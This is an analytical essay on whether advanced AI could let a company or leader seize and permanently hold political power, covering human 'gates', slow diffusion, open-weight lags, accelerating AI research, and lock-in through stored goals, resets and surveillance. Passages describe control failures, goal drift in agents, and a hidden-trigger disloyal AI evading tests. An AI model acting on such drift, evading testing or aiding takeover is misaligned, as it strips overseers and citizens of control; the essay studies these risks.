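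The calculation could understate the effect of AI, because automated forces might prevent coups as well. It could also overstate the effect, because people who can no longer protest or vote may turn to other methods, and because a regime that never hears criticism may make worse mistakes.

Amodei describes a world divided into several autocratic blocs, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where none can conquer the others but each has AI that its own population can't match. The balance of power would protect the governments but not the people under them. Amodei claims that such regimes would be very difficult to overthrow, not that they would last forever. A regime that was safe from its own people could still lose a war if the balance between the blocs failed.

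## The sceptical view that political power stays contestable

Sceptics doubt that whoever commands the strongest AI can use it to take command of a state, as fears of AI takeover, AI-enabled coups and governments that nobody can remove assume. They may accept that AI will become extremely capable, and even that one company or ministry will control most of it. But they argue that a state also needs officials to process its orders, armed units to enforce them and a public that mostly goes along, and that any of these people can refuse. They add that putting AI to political use takes time, during which rivals can catch up.

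### Where people still have to go along

In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) consider a government that lets AI agents run its computing infrastructure and then finds that it can't make them stop a program. Most of the paper is technical, but in an appendix on what such a failure would mean for politics, they write that "political power is not stored in a data centre."

They place two human gates between the technical failure and a change of regime. A human gate is a step that cannot happen unless people decide, cooperate or fail to resist. At the first gate, officials, commanders, operators and suppliers decide whether to comply. At the second, somebody has to win an open contest over who runs the country, and needs enough force and legitimacy to make the new authority effective. In their account the path can stop at any of seven stages:

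| Stage | What happens | Result if the path stops here |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Agencies buy similar AI systems, which come to share data | A hidden common weakness |
| Crisis delegation | In an emergency, several offices each hand over some authority | Reversible, if the delegations expire |
| Composition | The delegated powers combine, and officials can't independently verify a stop order | Possible loss of control over the computers |
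| Discovery | The executive tries to stop a system | A serious incident, if recovery works |
| Institutional use (first gate) | Officials stop issuing orders the systems would reject, or a leader turns the systems on rivals | Captured institutions, or a more authoritarian government |
| Seizure (second gate) | Elites present a contested situation as settled, and armed units comply | A coup attempt, successful if it displaces the executive |
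| Rewriting the rules | Emergency structures persist and the rules of succession change | A new regime |

The first four stages are technical and administrative. Sahoo and Shenk argue that going beyond them requires a human political project, so when a ministry loses control of its AI, the problem is grave but the minister remains in office. They also distinguish a coup from a slower route, in which a leader already in office uses AI to limit opposition. They think the slower route is probably more plausible because it doesn't require AI systems to act together against anyone.

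Turkey's failed coup of July 2016 illustrates the second gate. Part of the army occupied bridges in Istanbul and made the state broadcaster announce a military takeover. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan reached a private news channel by video call and urged people into the streets, and the coup collapsed within a day. The plotters had seized some of the infrastructure they needed, but the president could still dispute their claim to have won. In Myanmar in 2021, the generals took power through an ordinary human chain of command, and their control of communications helped them consolidate it afterwards.

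Sahoo and Shenk use both cases to show what a serious account has to include, and say that history cannot validate a pathway that runs through AI agents. History cannot rule out such a pathway either. The Turkish case is also less reassuring about leaders already in office, since Erdoğan declared a state of emergency within a week of the coup attempt and it lasted two years.

### Concentrated power that people can still take back

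A small group might gain power and still not keep it for good. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) analyses how each route to catastrophe might fail, and holds that concentrated power does not by itself establish permanent disempowerment. Permanent disempowerment requires that humanity lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and permanently lack any realistic way to regain it. Neither dependence on AI nor a temporary handover of authority is enough.

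The sceptical view sets a high standard of evidence for lock-in. Proof that three companies own most of the world's AI would show that authority is moving into fewer hands. Proving lock-in would also require showing that the public had lost its practical ability to challenge decisions and revise the arrangement, and that no election, strike, split among the rulers or foreign intervention could restore it. A low estimate of the chance of recovery wouldn't be enough, because a forecaster can consider recovery unlikely while it remains possible. History also supports this view, since every past regime that looked immovable either has fallen or is still young.

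The standard has two weaknesses. Nobody can meet it in advance, so a government that waited for proof of permanence would act too late if the danger were real. It is also unclear how the standard applies to the case that most worries people concerned about coups, in which a very small group, say 20 people, rules the world through obedient AI. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that their measure of human agency leaves open how influence is distributed among people. On one reading, humanity would keep its agency because the 20 rulers would still be directing civilisation, even though everyone else had lost theirs.

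### Why adoption may be slow

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, even if the technology improves fast. They distinguish between inventing a method, making useful products, and diffusion, the spread of those products through the economy. Diffusion can go only as fast as people and organisations change how they work. It is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because buyers there want evidence and regulators demand it.

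Factory owners, for example, gained little from replacing one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, rearranged the factory floor and reorganised the work, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's capability, which depends on its developers, from its power to affect the world, which depends on what people connect it to and allow it to do.

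If they are right, a would-be ruler can't turn a highly capable AI model directly into an obedient army. A defence ministry that wanted to replace its infantry would need factories, depots, trained mechanics, a doctrine for using the machines and several years of budgets. Each of these would give a legislature, a rival service or a newspaper another chance to notice and object. Even a small office is hard to automate. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the research group Epoch AI gave six AI models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, and concluded that the models could not yet replace its staff.

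The argument is weaker for AI companies and armies at war, which are also the organisations that matter most in the coup scenarios. AI companies can adopt AI very quickly because the people using it also built it and no regulator has to approve the change. Armies at war can also adopt it very quickly because they accept risks that a hospital would not, as Israel's army did with the Lavender targeting system.

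The claim that AI will spread slowly is also about timing, and it gives little indication of where the process ends. Electric power eventually reached nearly every factory. A country that took 40 years to automate its police and army would have that time to write safeguards, which is a real advantage, but it would end up with the same machines as a country that automated quickly. Slow diffusion is no objection to the argument that people will gradually lose leverage, since its proponents already expect a gradual process, though critics doubt that people would put up with it.

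### How far ahead the leaders are

Sceptics and people who fear concentrated power disagree most about whether one actor could get far enough ahead, for long enough, to use the advantage. Some recent measurements compare the best closed models, which companies keep on their own computers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimated that the best open-weight model was about three months behind publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026. The lag is the number of days since one of those closed models first reached the open-weight model's score on a general index. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags grow by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight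 model, and Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November.

The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where an advantage might be most useful to someone attacking a state. Barry's October analysis from Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the top open-weight model matched the score of the closed frontier six to seven months earlier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a gap of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the gap has broadly held. On three new simulated networks, Kimi roughly matched a closed model released in June, although neither could complete the hardest network.

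Open-weight models matter because they guarantee everyone else a minimum level of AI capability. A court, an opposition party or a small country can run one without anybody's permission, and, as AISI points out, nobody can recall it after release. (AISI also regards this as a danger, because users can remove the safeguards.) But a plotter inside a leading company would also have to worry about the other leading companies, whose models are much closer in capability. No company had much of a lead among models on public sale in October, when Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind, according to Mantell and Stewart.

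These comparisons leave out unreleased models, and Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Someone plotting to seize power would use the private model. Access to equally capable models also doesn't give people equal power, since an opposition party with a rented server can do less with a model than a company that runs a million copies.

### What a lead of a few months is worth

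A lead measured in months says nothing about how different the two sides' abilities are until one knows how fast AI is improving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models reach a given time horizon about 4.4 months after closed ones. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes half the time. If horizons grow at a steady rate, the leader's advantage is

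leader's horizon ÷ follower's horizon = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

Mozilla has closed models doubling their horizon every 5.5 months, which gives a ratio of 1.74. The other rows below keep the same lag and change only the speed of progress:

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage | Follower's horizon when the leader's is 12 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 1.14 times | 10.6 hours |
| 5.5 months (Mozilla's estimate) | 1.74 times | 6.9 hours |
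| 2.75 months | 3.0 times | 4.0 hours |
| 1 month | 21 times | 34 minutes |

The follower is 4.4 months behind the leader in both the first and last rows. In the first row, the follower can do nearly everything the leader can. In the last row, the leader's AI can handle jobs that take a person one and a half working days, while the follower's can be relied on for jobs that take half an hour.

Some evidence suggests that AI progress is speeding up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. It examined internal data on released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). *AI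 Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models.

METR tentatively estimates that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration in AI progress, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work, especially work like persuading a general staff to change sides.

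If AI is speeding up the research that produces better AI, a developer that is ahead could use its AI to get further ahead. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what a doubling in the pace of AI progress would imply. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. If algorithms alone account for the extra speed, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better algorithms takes researchers' labour and computers for experiments. If the two matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so this improvement requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence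 within a year.

The crucial unknown is whether rivals speed up too. Suppose a company is three months ahead and doubles its pace while its rival does not. After a year, it leads by 15 months of progress at the old pace. If the rival also doubles its pace, the lead shrinks to a month and a half of calendar time, though the difference in ability stays the same. Mozilla's figures suggest that followers are gaining, since open-weight models double their horizons every 3.9 months. If leaders and followers both stayed on their current trends, the followers would catch up in about 11 months. But Mozilla measured public models, while METR also saw some that were not public.

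METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is reasonable for a company to protect, but the redactions leave governments and rivals who rely on the published version unable to tell how far ahead Anthropic is.

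Whether a lead lasts long enough to be used depends on the plan. Building a private army takes years, so a three-month lead would be gone long before the first robots left the factory. Disabling a government's communications and automated forces by hacking might take only a weekend, so the cybersecurity gap should worry a sceptic more than the general one. Even so, disabling an army would not give the plotter command of it, and they would still have millions of people to govern. The diffusion argument is much weaker against plans that only require breaking a country's institutions than against plans that require rebuilding them.

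### A company against the Pentagon

A 2026 dispute between the US government and Anthropic gives some evidence on whether a state can check a leading AI company. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Courts disagreed about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court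 to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November, when the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reviewed it in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*.

The Pentagon treated a supplier's control over its own models as a danger and acted on it, long before the supplier could threaten anyone with force. The company responded with lawsuits. The case is fairly reassuring for anyone who fears rule by a company's chief executive, and it supports nonplus's view that a government is strong enough to stop a company acting alone.

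The dispute is much less reassuring about heads of government. The restrictions Anthropic wanted were themselves checks on the executive, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar had counted limits enforced by suppliers among the few safeguards that a powerful leader couldn't simply remove. The executive penalised Anthropic for asking for these restrictions, and an appeals court let one of the penalties stand. The California ruling shows that a judge can still find against the government. But a president who wants AI without conditions may not need to win in every court if another company will sell it.

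### Voters in November 2026

Public resistance is the other check that sceptics rely on. In the November 2026 midterm elections, Democrats won both houses of the US Congress by wide margins and are due to take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, describes AI as a newly prominent issue. Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. WilmerHale expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

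In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the publication Transformer judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups that favour AI safety did well, and Transformer thinks strong AI legislation has become much more likely. Any bill would still need President Trump's signature.

The election result counts against the idea that money from AI companies already buys political outcomes. It also suggests that resistance might start with issues like electricity bills, which people care about even if they have no opinion about superintelligence. But the result doesn't amount to a revolt against AI, and the election didn't test whether voters could remove a government that had automated its police and army.

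### What happens when machines replace the people at the gates

The reply to the sceptics is that automation removes the human decisions they rely on. If AI does the work of most officials and commanders, few people are left to make those decisions. Erdoğan's televised video call during the 2016 coup attempt in Turkey worked because soldiers and civilians heard it and acted on it. Machines that obeyed only the plotters would not have responded to it.

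This reply also limits what the evidence of 2026 can prove. The Pentagon, the courts and the voters all acted in a country where people still do nearly all the work of government and count all the votes. Their behaviour is good evidence about whether AI companies can dominate such a country. But it is weak evidence about how likely correction is to fail if machines take over that work, and the argument depends on that likelihood.

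Sceptics can answer that people can also block automation itself, because somebody has to fund the machines, test them and order the human soldiers to stand down. This is true, but people will make those decisions for other reasons. A legislator who votes for police robots is voting for cheaper policing, and it may be the tenth such purchase in ten years. The decisive vote may have taken place a decade before anyone asks whether the government could refuse to leave office.

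The gates therefore mostly move earlier, into procurement, where they are harder to recognise. This makes the sceptics' case depend on foresight more than they usually admit. Sahoo and Shenk recommend letting ordinary operations stay integrated while separate, simple and independent components hold the powers to verify, revoke and recover. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI diffuses slowly, a country could have time to build such components into its automated forces from the start.

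Sahoo and Shenk say that an authority has effective control of a system when it can see what the system is doing, give it an authenticated order, have the order carried out in time and confirm the result with evidence that does not come from the system alone. A legislature could test for this by requiring drills in which a court orders an automated unit to stand down against its commander's wishes. If such drills kept succeeding as automation spread, and ministries that handed their casework to AI could take it back within weeks, the sceptics would have much better evidence than they have now. One real case in which automated police carried out an order that a court had forbidden, and nobody could stop them, would be strong evidence against the sceptics, even if it happened in a small country.

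The relevant lead is the gap between the leading company's best unreleased model and the best models available to its rivals and its government. If auditors with full access kept finding that this gap was too small to matter, even as progress sped up, a seizure of power by one company would look far-fetched. If the gap kept widening, a seizure would be plausible, especially if the company's government didn't know about the gap.

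A few more years without an AI-enabled coup would be weak evidence for the sceptical view, because sceptics and their opponents both expect coups to be difficult as long as soldiers are human.

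## Whether a political order can be made permanent

A regime that overcame every point at which people could stop it would still have to last, and few regimes have lasted even a few centuries. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman) argues that this record is a poor guide to what AGI would make possible. It extends to whole institutions an argument that Riedel (2021) made in *Value lock-in notes* about a single AI agent with fixed goals.

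"AGI and Lock-In" argues that people could store a detailed goal without losing any of it and build AI-staffed institutions that keep pursuing it faithfully. The paper also argues that an institution with uncontested military and economic superiority could then stop anyone from disrupting it for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

### Storing a goal without loss

A written constitution records only a small part of what its drafters meant. Nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a technology they never imagined, and they didn't write down enough for anyone to work out their answer. With AGI, people could store a mind as well as a text. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagine an AI that spends a long time with an institution's founders, learning how they would decide borderline cases, so that later officials can consult it. Software emulations of the founders' brains could serve the same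 purpose, if they become possible. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the US Constitution means.

The stored mind is a very long string of digits, and hardware faults will occasionally change one. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and go by the majority. If each copy has a 1% chance of being wrong and the copies fail independently, a majority of three is wrong only when at least two fail:

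3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

If each copy of a piece of data independently has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least two of three copies fail is about 0.03%. With five copies, at least three have to fail, and the chance drops to about 0.001%. Each further pair of copies divides it by roughly 30. The system can then overwrite the faulty copies, so errors don't accumulate over centuries. More efficient error-correcting codes give the same protection with much less storage.

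An earthquake could destroy every copy of the institution's goal stored in one building, so failures among those copies would not be independent. The institution would therefore keep copies all over the Earth and replace any that it lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could then erase the goal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider this step of the argument solid, and they seem right, because engineers already use these techniques.

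### Copies that make the same mistake

An AI might not keep acting on a goal even if the goal is stored perfectly. Developers first have to give the AI that goal, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant institution would face an easier version of this problem than AI companies do. It would need only human-level AI, and it could use slow, expensive methods because it would have no competitors. Its founders might also accept an AI that only approximately shared their values.

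The harder problem is value drift, an unintended change in goals over time. A governing AI has to keep learning, and if its goals are mixed up with the rest of what it knows, as people's seem to be, learning could alter them. The meaning of a goal could also shift. For example, an AI instructed to guarantee every citizen a vote might have to decide whether a software copy of a citizen gets one. Error correction would not detect either change, because the hardware would still be storing and processing every digit correctly.

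A majority vote among copies of the AI doesn't settle the matter either, because copies that learn the same things tend to go wrong together. Suppose half of the 1% error rate comes from a flaw that all the copies share:

| Copies voting | Majority wrong, if errors are independent | Majority wrong, if half the errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.51% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 0.50% |

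With a thousand copies, the majority would still be wrong 0.5% of the time.

Current language models share many of their errors, even when different companies built them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean their errors rose and fell exactly together. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation between 0.1 and 0.3. Better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors.

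These are factual mistakes, not changes of goal. But identical copies of one AI would presumably be at least as alike as models from rival companies. The institution could deliberately train its copies differently, but they might then also understand the goal differently.

Some experiments have directly tested whether AI agents keep to their goals. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), all the agents tended to drift further from their instructions when a long task required them to adapt and something in the environment pushed them towards a different goal. Newer agents do better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models running a simulated hedge fund mostly kept maximising profit under pressure. But when given the record of a weaker agent that had drifted, they often drifted too and failed to correct course. A government that lasted a million years would have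 to hand over its records many times, and each handover could pass on drift in the same way.

### Resetting, re-testing and consulting the original

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recommend voting only as a safeguard against random drift. To prevent other kinds of drift, an institution could often reset its AI systems to a thoroughly tested state. The systems would then lose what they had learned since the last reset, so an AI general reset every month would have to keep relearning the state of the war. Where a job requires long experience, less experienced copies could supervise the experienced system and approve each of its decisions. They wouldn't have to follow all of its reasoning as long as they could block anything catastrophic.

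For important decisions, the institution could start up the original version of the AI, which has had no chance to drift. It could give several copies of the original the same facts in different orders and compare their conclusions. If the conclusions depended on the order, the institution would know that the goal alone had not determined them. But someone would have to brief the copies, and after a thousand years the briefing would describe a world they had never seen. Whoever wrote it could slant it, or pass on drift as the hedge-fund records did.

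The institution could also keep testing its systems by simulating crises and by using tools that read their internal workings. Simulations could miss a disloyal AI that misbehaves only when it sees an input its testers can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. The arguments that cause a system to drift might also sway the testers who study them.

One crude way for an institution to stay stable is to avoid thinking about whatever might destabilise it. It could ban philosophical inquiry, or stop technological progress so that no new dilemmas arise. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate in this way. But a civilisation that stopped inventing too early might be unable to leave Earth before the changing Sun kills all complex life in one or two billion years. And if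 AI systems can suffer, constantly resetting and interrogating them to keep an institution stable might itself be a moral catastrophe.

These remedies suit dogmatic regimes better than thoughtful ones. A regime that only wants obedience can treat every change of mind as a fault, but one that wants to discover what is right has to let some arguments change its mind, so it needs a way to distinguish learning from drift. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate practically all the internal drift it wanted to. They are less certain of this step than of the other two, because they cannot identify and exclude every possible source of drift.

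### A power with nobody left to stop it

A dominant institution would use loyal AI to run its factories, its army and everything else it needed, so the public could not harm it by refusing to work. It could even assign an AI to watch each person. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman estimate that computing power comparable to a human brain's rented for about $10 an hour in 2022. At that price, watching one person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 a year, several times the world's average income. Watching everyone this way therefore depends on computing becoming much cheaper and the economy much richer, as they expect.

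Much less surveillance might be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival power, or leaving for space to start one there. It might not have to censor anything, because the opinions of people who can't threaten a government don't endanger it. The main doubt Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman raise is about hacking, since an attack might do worldwide damage if power were highly centralised but could not if it were decentralised.

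Natural disasters would be less dangerous to such an institution than to people. A large asteroid or volcanic eruption threatens humanity mainly by darkening the sky for years and killing crops, but AI systems with nuclear power or stored fuel could keep running until the sky cleared. An alien civilisation might be strong enough to overthrow the institution, but first contact is probably billions of years away, according to the models that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite.

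### Four things that used to end regimes

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that past instability is weak evidence about the future, and they discuss four of its causes, beginning with foreign intervention. The Aztec empire had lasted about a century when Spanish conquistadors and their local allies destroyed it. Foreigners can also cause change without invading. Japan had almost given up guns, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. A world government would face no foreign intervention or influence. None has ever existed, but one has been technically feasible for only a short time, so its absence so far is weak evidence about the future.

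Ageing and death are the second cause. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. Both could be right if most dictators lose power for reasons other than old age and the regimes that outlive them change course under the next leader. AI systems would not age, and medicine might eventually stop people from ageing too.

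New technology has changed societies by favouring new values. Farming led people to live in larger groups, which encouraged hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. This kind of change would end at technological maturity, when a civilisation has invented everything important. It might stop mattering sooner if one coalition already controls nearly everything, because a new invention would be unlikely to help a powerless group enough to overtake that coalition.

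The last cause is internal rebellion. A rebellion can succeed because the regime's soldiers join it or stand aside, or because the rebels defeat soldiers who stay loyal. Loyal automated forces would remove the first possibility, and a large enough military advantage over the rebels would remove the second.

A permanent regime would have to deal with rebellion, foreign rivals, the ageing of its leader and unexpected inventions. A president who never gives up emergency powers may have dealt with rebellion, but still faces the other three.

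### The arithmetic of a million years

If a regime has the same small chance h of collapsing each year, its chance of surviving for T years is

P(survival to T) = exp(−hT)

where exp(x) means the number 2.718 raised to the power x. For an even chance of lasting a million years, hT has to be about 0.69, so h must be about 0.0000007, or one chance in 1.4 million each year.

Past states fell far short of this. Samuel Arbesman found that the lifetimes of 41 empires roughly fitted this formula, with an average of 220 years, according to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*. That implies an h of about 0.45% a year, some 6,500 times too high, and only about one such empire in a hundred would last a thousand years. *The vulnerability of aging states* (Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues, 2023) used a larger set of premodern states and found that the risk, instead of being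 constant, rose steeply for about two centuries after a state formed and then levelled off. The data cover many kinds of ending, from a new ruling elite to complete collapse, as Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) notes.

Even without human enemies, a regime would have to withstand natural disasters better than humanity can. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an estimate by Ord that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse. That is about 0.000001 a year, which is already above the limit. An equally vulnerable regime that faced no other danger would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years.

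Nobody could confirm by observation that a regime's yearly risk of ending is low enough to make it permanent. Even if the regime had survived for a thousand years, we could conclude only that its yearly risk was probably below about 0.3%. The case for permanence has to rest on the mechanisms that keep the regime in power and how likely they are to work. If there is a 20% chance that they work almost perfectly and an 80% chance that they leave a risk of 1% a year, the regime has about a 20% chance of lasting a thousand years and about the same chance of lasting a million.

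Leaving aliens aside, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that a society could be made stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20%. They are less confident about trillions of years than about millions, partly because physicists have studied the universe for only a few centuries and may have missed something. The 20% is the probability that such stability is feasible, and does not include the chance that anyone will try to achieve it or succeed.

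### Power that becomes safer with age

The formula assumes that h, the yearly risk of losing power, never changes. In MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", a regime uses each period in power to secure a longer one, so its yearly risk keeps shrinking. Suppose the risk starts at 1% and halves every fifty years. Over all future time, hT becomes the sum 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + ..., which equals 1, so the regime has a 37% chance of never falling. If the risk stayed at 1%, the regime would have less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years.

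A regime on this path would not have to secure permanence in advance, or even want it at first. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a group could secure a few decades of stability, learn from the experience, and gradually decide which values to fix. MacAskill thinks the American founders may have started such a process. Their liberal values have survived in a modified form for about 250 years, and could last far longer if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds those values into institutions that AI enforces. However, escape velocity requires a regime to become more stable as it ages, and the states that Scheffer and colleagues studied became more fragile and then stayed that way. MacAskill could reply that their rulers had no means of controlling what happened after they died.

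AGI might provide several ways to make a political order permanent. One is immortality. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman warn that copies of a person might each pursue their own happiness and come into conflict with one another. They expect purpose-built AI to be more reliable.

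Another way to make a political order permanent is to design the next generation. A dictator who could choose the preferences of future citizens would not need to watch them, because they would sincerely support the regime. Designing the next generation could also lock in the values of a society without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better ideas replace them, and MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works the same way. If so, parents could end moral progress by making sure that their children shared their morals.

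People might also modify themselves. A religious zealot could choose to become incapable of doubt, and a party member could prove their loyalty by making it permanent. MacAskill worries that social pressure could lead ordinary people to give themselves an unshakeable abhorrence of views their community considers unacceptable. This would matter most if they later held power for a very long time.

A political order could become permanent even without a dominant institution if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks this could happen in space. If nobody can conquer a defended star system, whoever gets there first can keep it, and the method of allocating star systems could permanently set the balance of power. An auction, for example, would favour whoever was richest at the time.

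MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. This is a personal judgement, and he does not calculate it from the mechanisms that would cause the fall. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes spread around their average. Most of the uncertainty would remain, since the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, would shrink by only about 18%. The estimate is consistent with either a one-in-three chance that this century settles everything or a certainty that it settles part of it.

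### Competition and decay

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects that immortality produces neither stable values nor a takeover. Firms, cities and nations can outlive any person, yet their values change. Software doesn't age, but it tends to deteriorate as programmers keep altering it. Hanson also doubts that AI will keep its values isolated from what it learns. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman accept that learning could change an AI's values, so they propose resetting and supervising AI systems, whereas a nation cannot restore its officials to an earlier state or read their thoughts.

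Hanson also objects that control costs too much. *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?* (2021) responds to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky had suggested that rulers could keep digital people (minds running as software) in a virtual world that reset itself whenever something threatened the regime. Hanson calls this "crazy expensive" because digital people would do most of the work in a competitive economy, and copies restored from generations ago would know only the jobs of their own time. Rival societies that didn't pay for resets and spies would grow faster and win. A commenter on Hanson's post replied that a regime could reduce the cost by resetting its people's minds but keeping the results of their research.

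In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Karnofsky describes lock-in as an underdeveloped part of his series of essays on why this century may matter more than any other. He writes that technology could remove most sources of change, such as death, generational turnover and a government's limited ability to see what is going on, but concedes that it seems less likely to stop societies from attacking one another.

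Karnofsky gives three reasons why competition might stop too. The first country to automate science could turn a few months' lead into the equivalent of several centuries, the great powers could divide up the galaxy by treaty, or space settlements might be easier to defend than to attack. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* gives a very similar list: a world government, strong coordination between states, or a strong defensive advantage. Assadi finds it hard to see what else would keep competition from leading to a world almost nobody would have chosen, as it did with the rise of agriculture. Hanson also worries about world government and a strong defensive advantage. They disagree mainly about how likely such conditions are, and Hanson doubts in particular that one AI project will suddenly pull far ahead of the others.

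Continued competition would not necessarily prevent lock-in. Karnofsky points out that competition could fill the galaxy with the most productive and aggressive beings, whoever won the individual wars. The kind of society that prevailed would then be predictable, even though no ruler would be permanent. Reaching that point could count as lock-in under the definition based on uncertainty.

A world government without competitors might decay. Hanson raises this as a question in *Will World Government Rot?*, noting that large software systems become so tangled that people eventually discard them, that legal codes grow more complicated until someone like the emperor Justinian simplifies them, and that industries with very few firms innovate less. These comparisons don't settle whether decay would bring the government down or leave it in power but increasingly bad at governing.

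In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson later argued that a world government of any existing kind probably wouldn't last long, but a more competent kind might. His example is futarchy, a system in which betting markets choose the policies most likely to achieve agreed goals. A world futarchy with the goals of preserving itself and keeping its residents happy might be very good at preventing rivals from emerging.

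Attempts to prevent a bad lock-in could help cause one. A long reflection would need some authority strong enough to hold back competition, and Hanson thinks such an authority could easily freeze values itself. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly warns that totalitarians could capture international bodies that monitor dangerous technologies.

### Permanent rule and permanent values

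A regime's rulers and its values can each persist without the other. An immortal dictator might adopt a new religion and convert the whole government to it. Under a constitution enforced by AI, voters might choose a new president every four years but be unable to amend the constitution. MacAskill considers the persistence of values much more important than the survival of any person or regime.

Making a regime's values permanent is probably harder than keeping a living ruler in power. The ruler's AI guards only have to obey, and they can ask what an unclear order means. Once a regime's founders are dead, someone has to apply their wishes to situations they never considered, and value drift is most dangerous at that point. Storing the founders' minds is an attempt to keep them available for questions.

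Values may last longer than the history of fallen states suggests. Justinian's empire is long gone, but Napoleon adapted its legal code, and European conquests then spread it around the world. But the code survived because later rulers found it useful and were free to change it, which is a much weaker kind of persistence than AI enforcement would provide.

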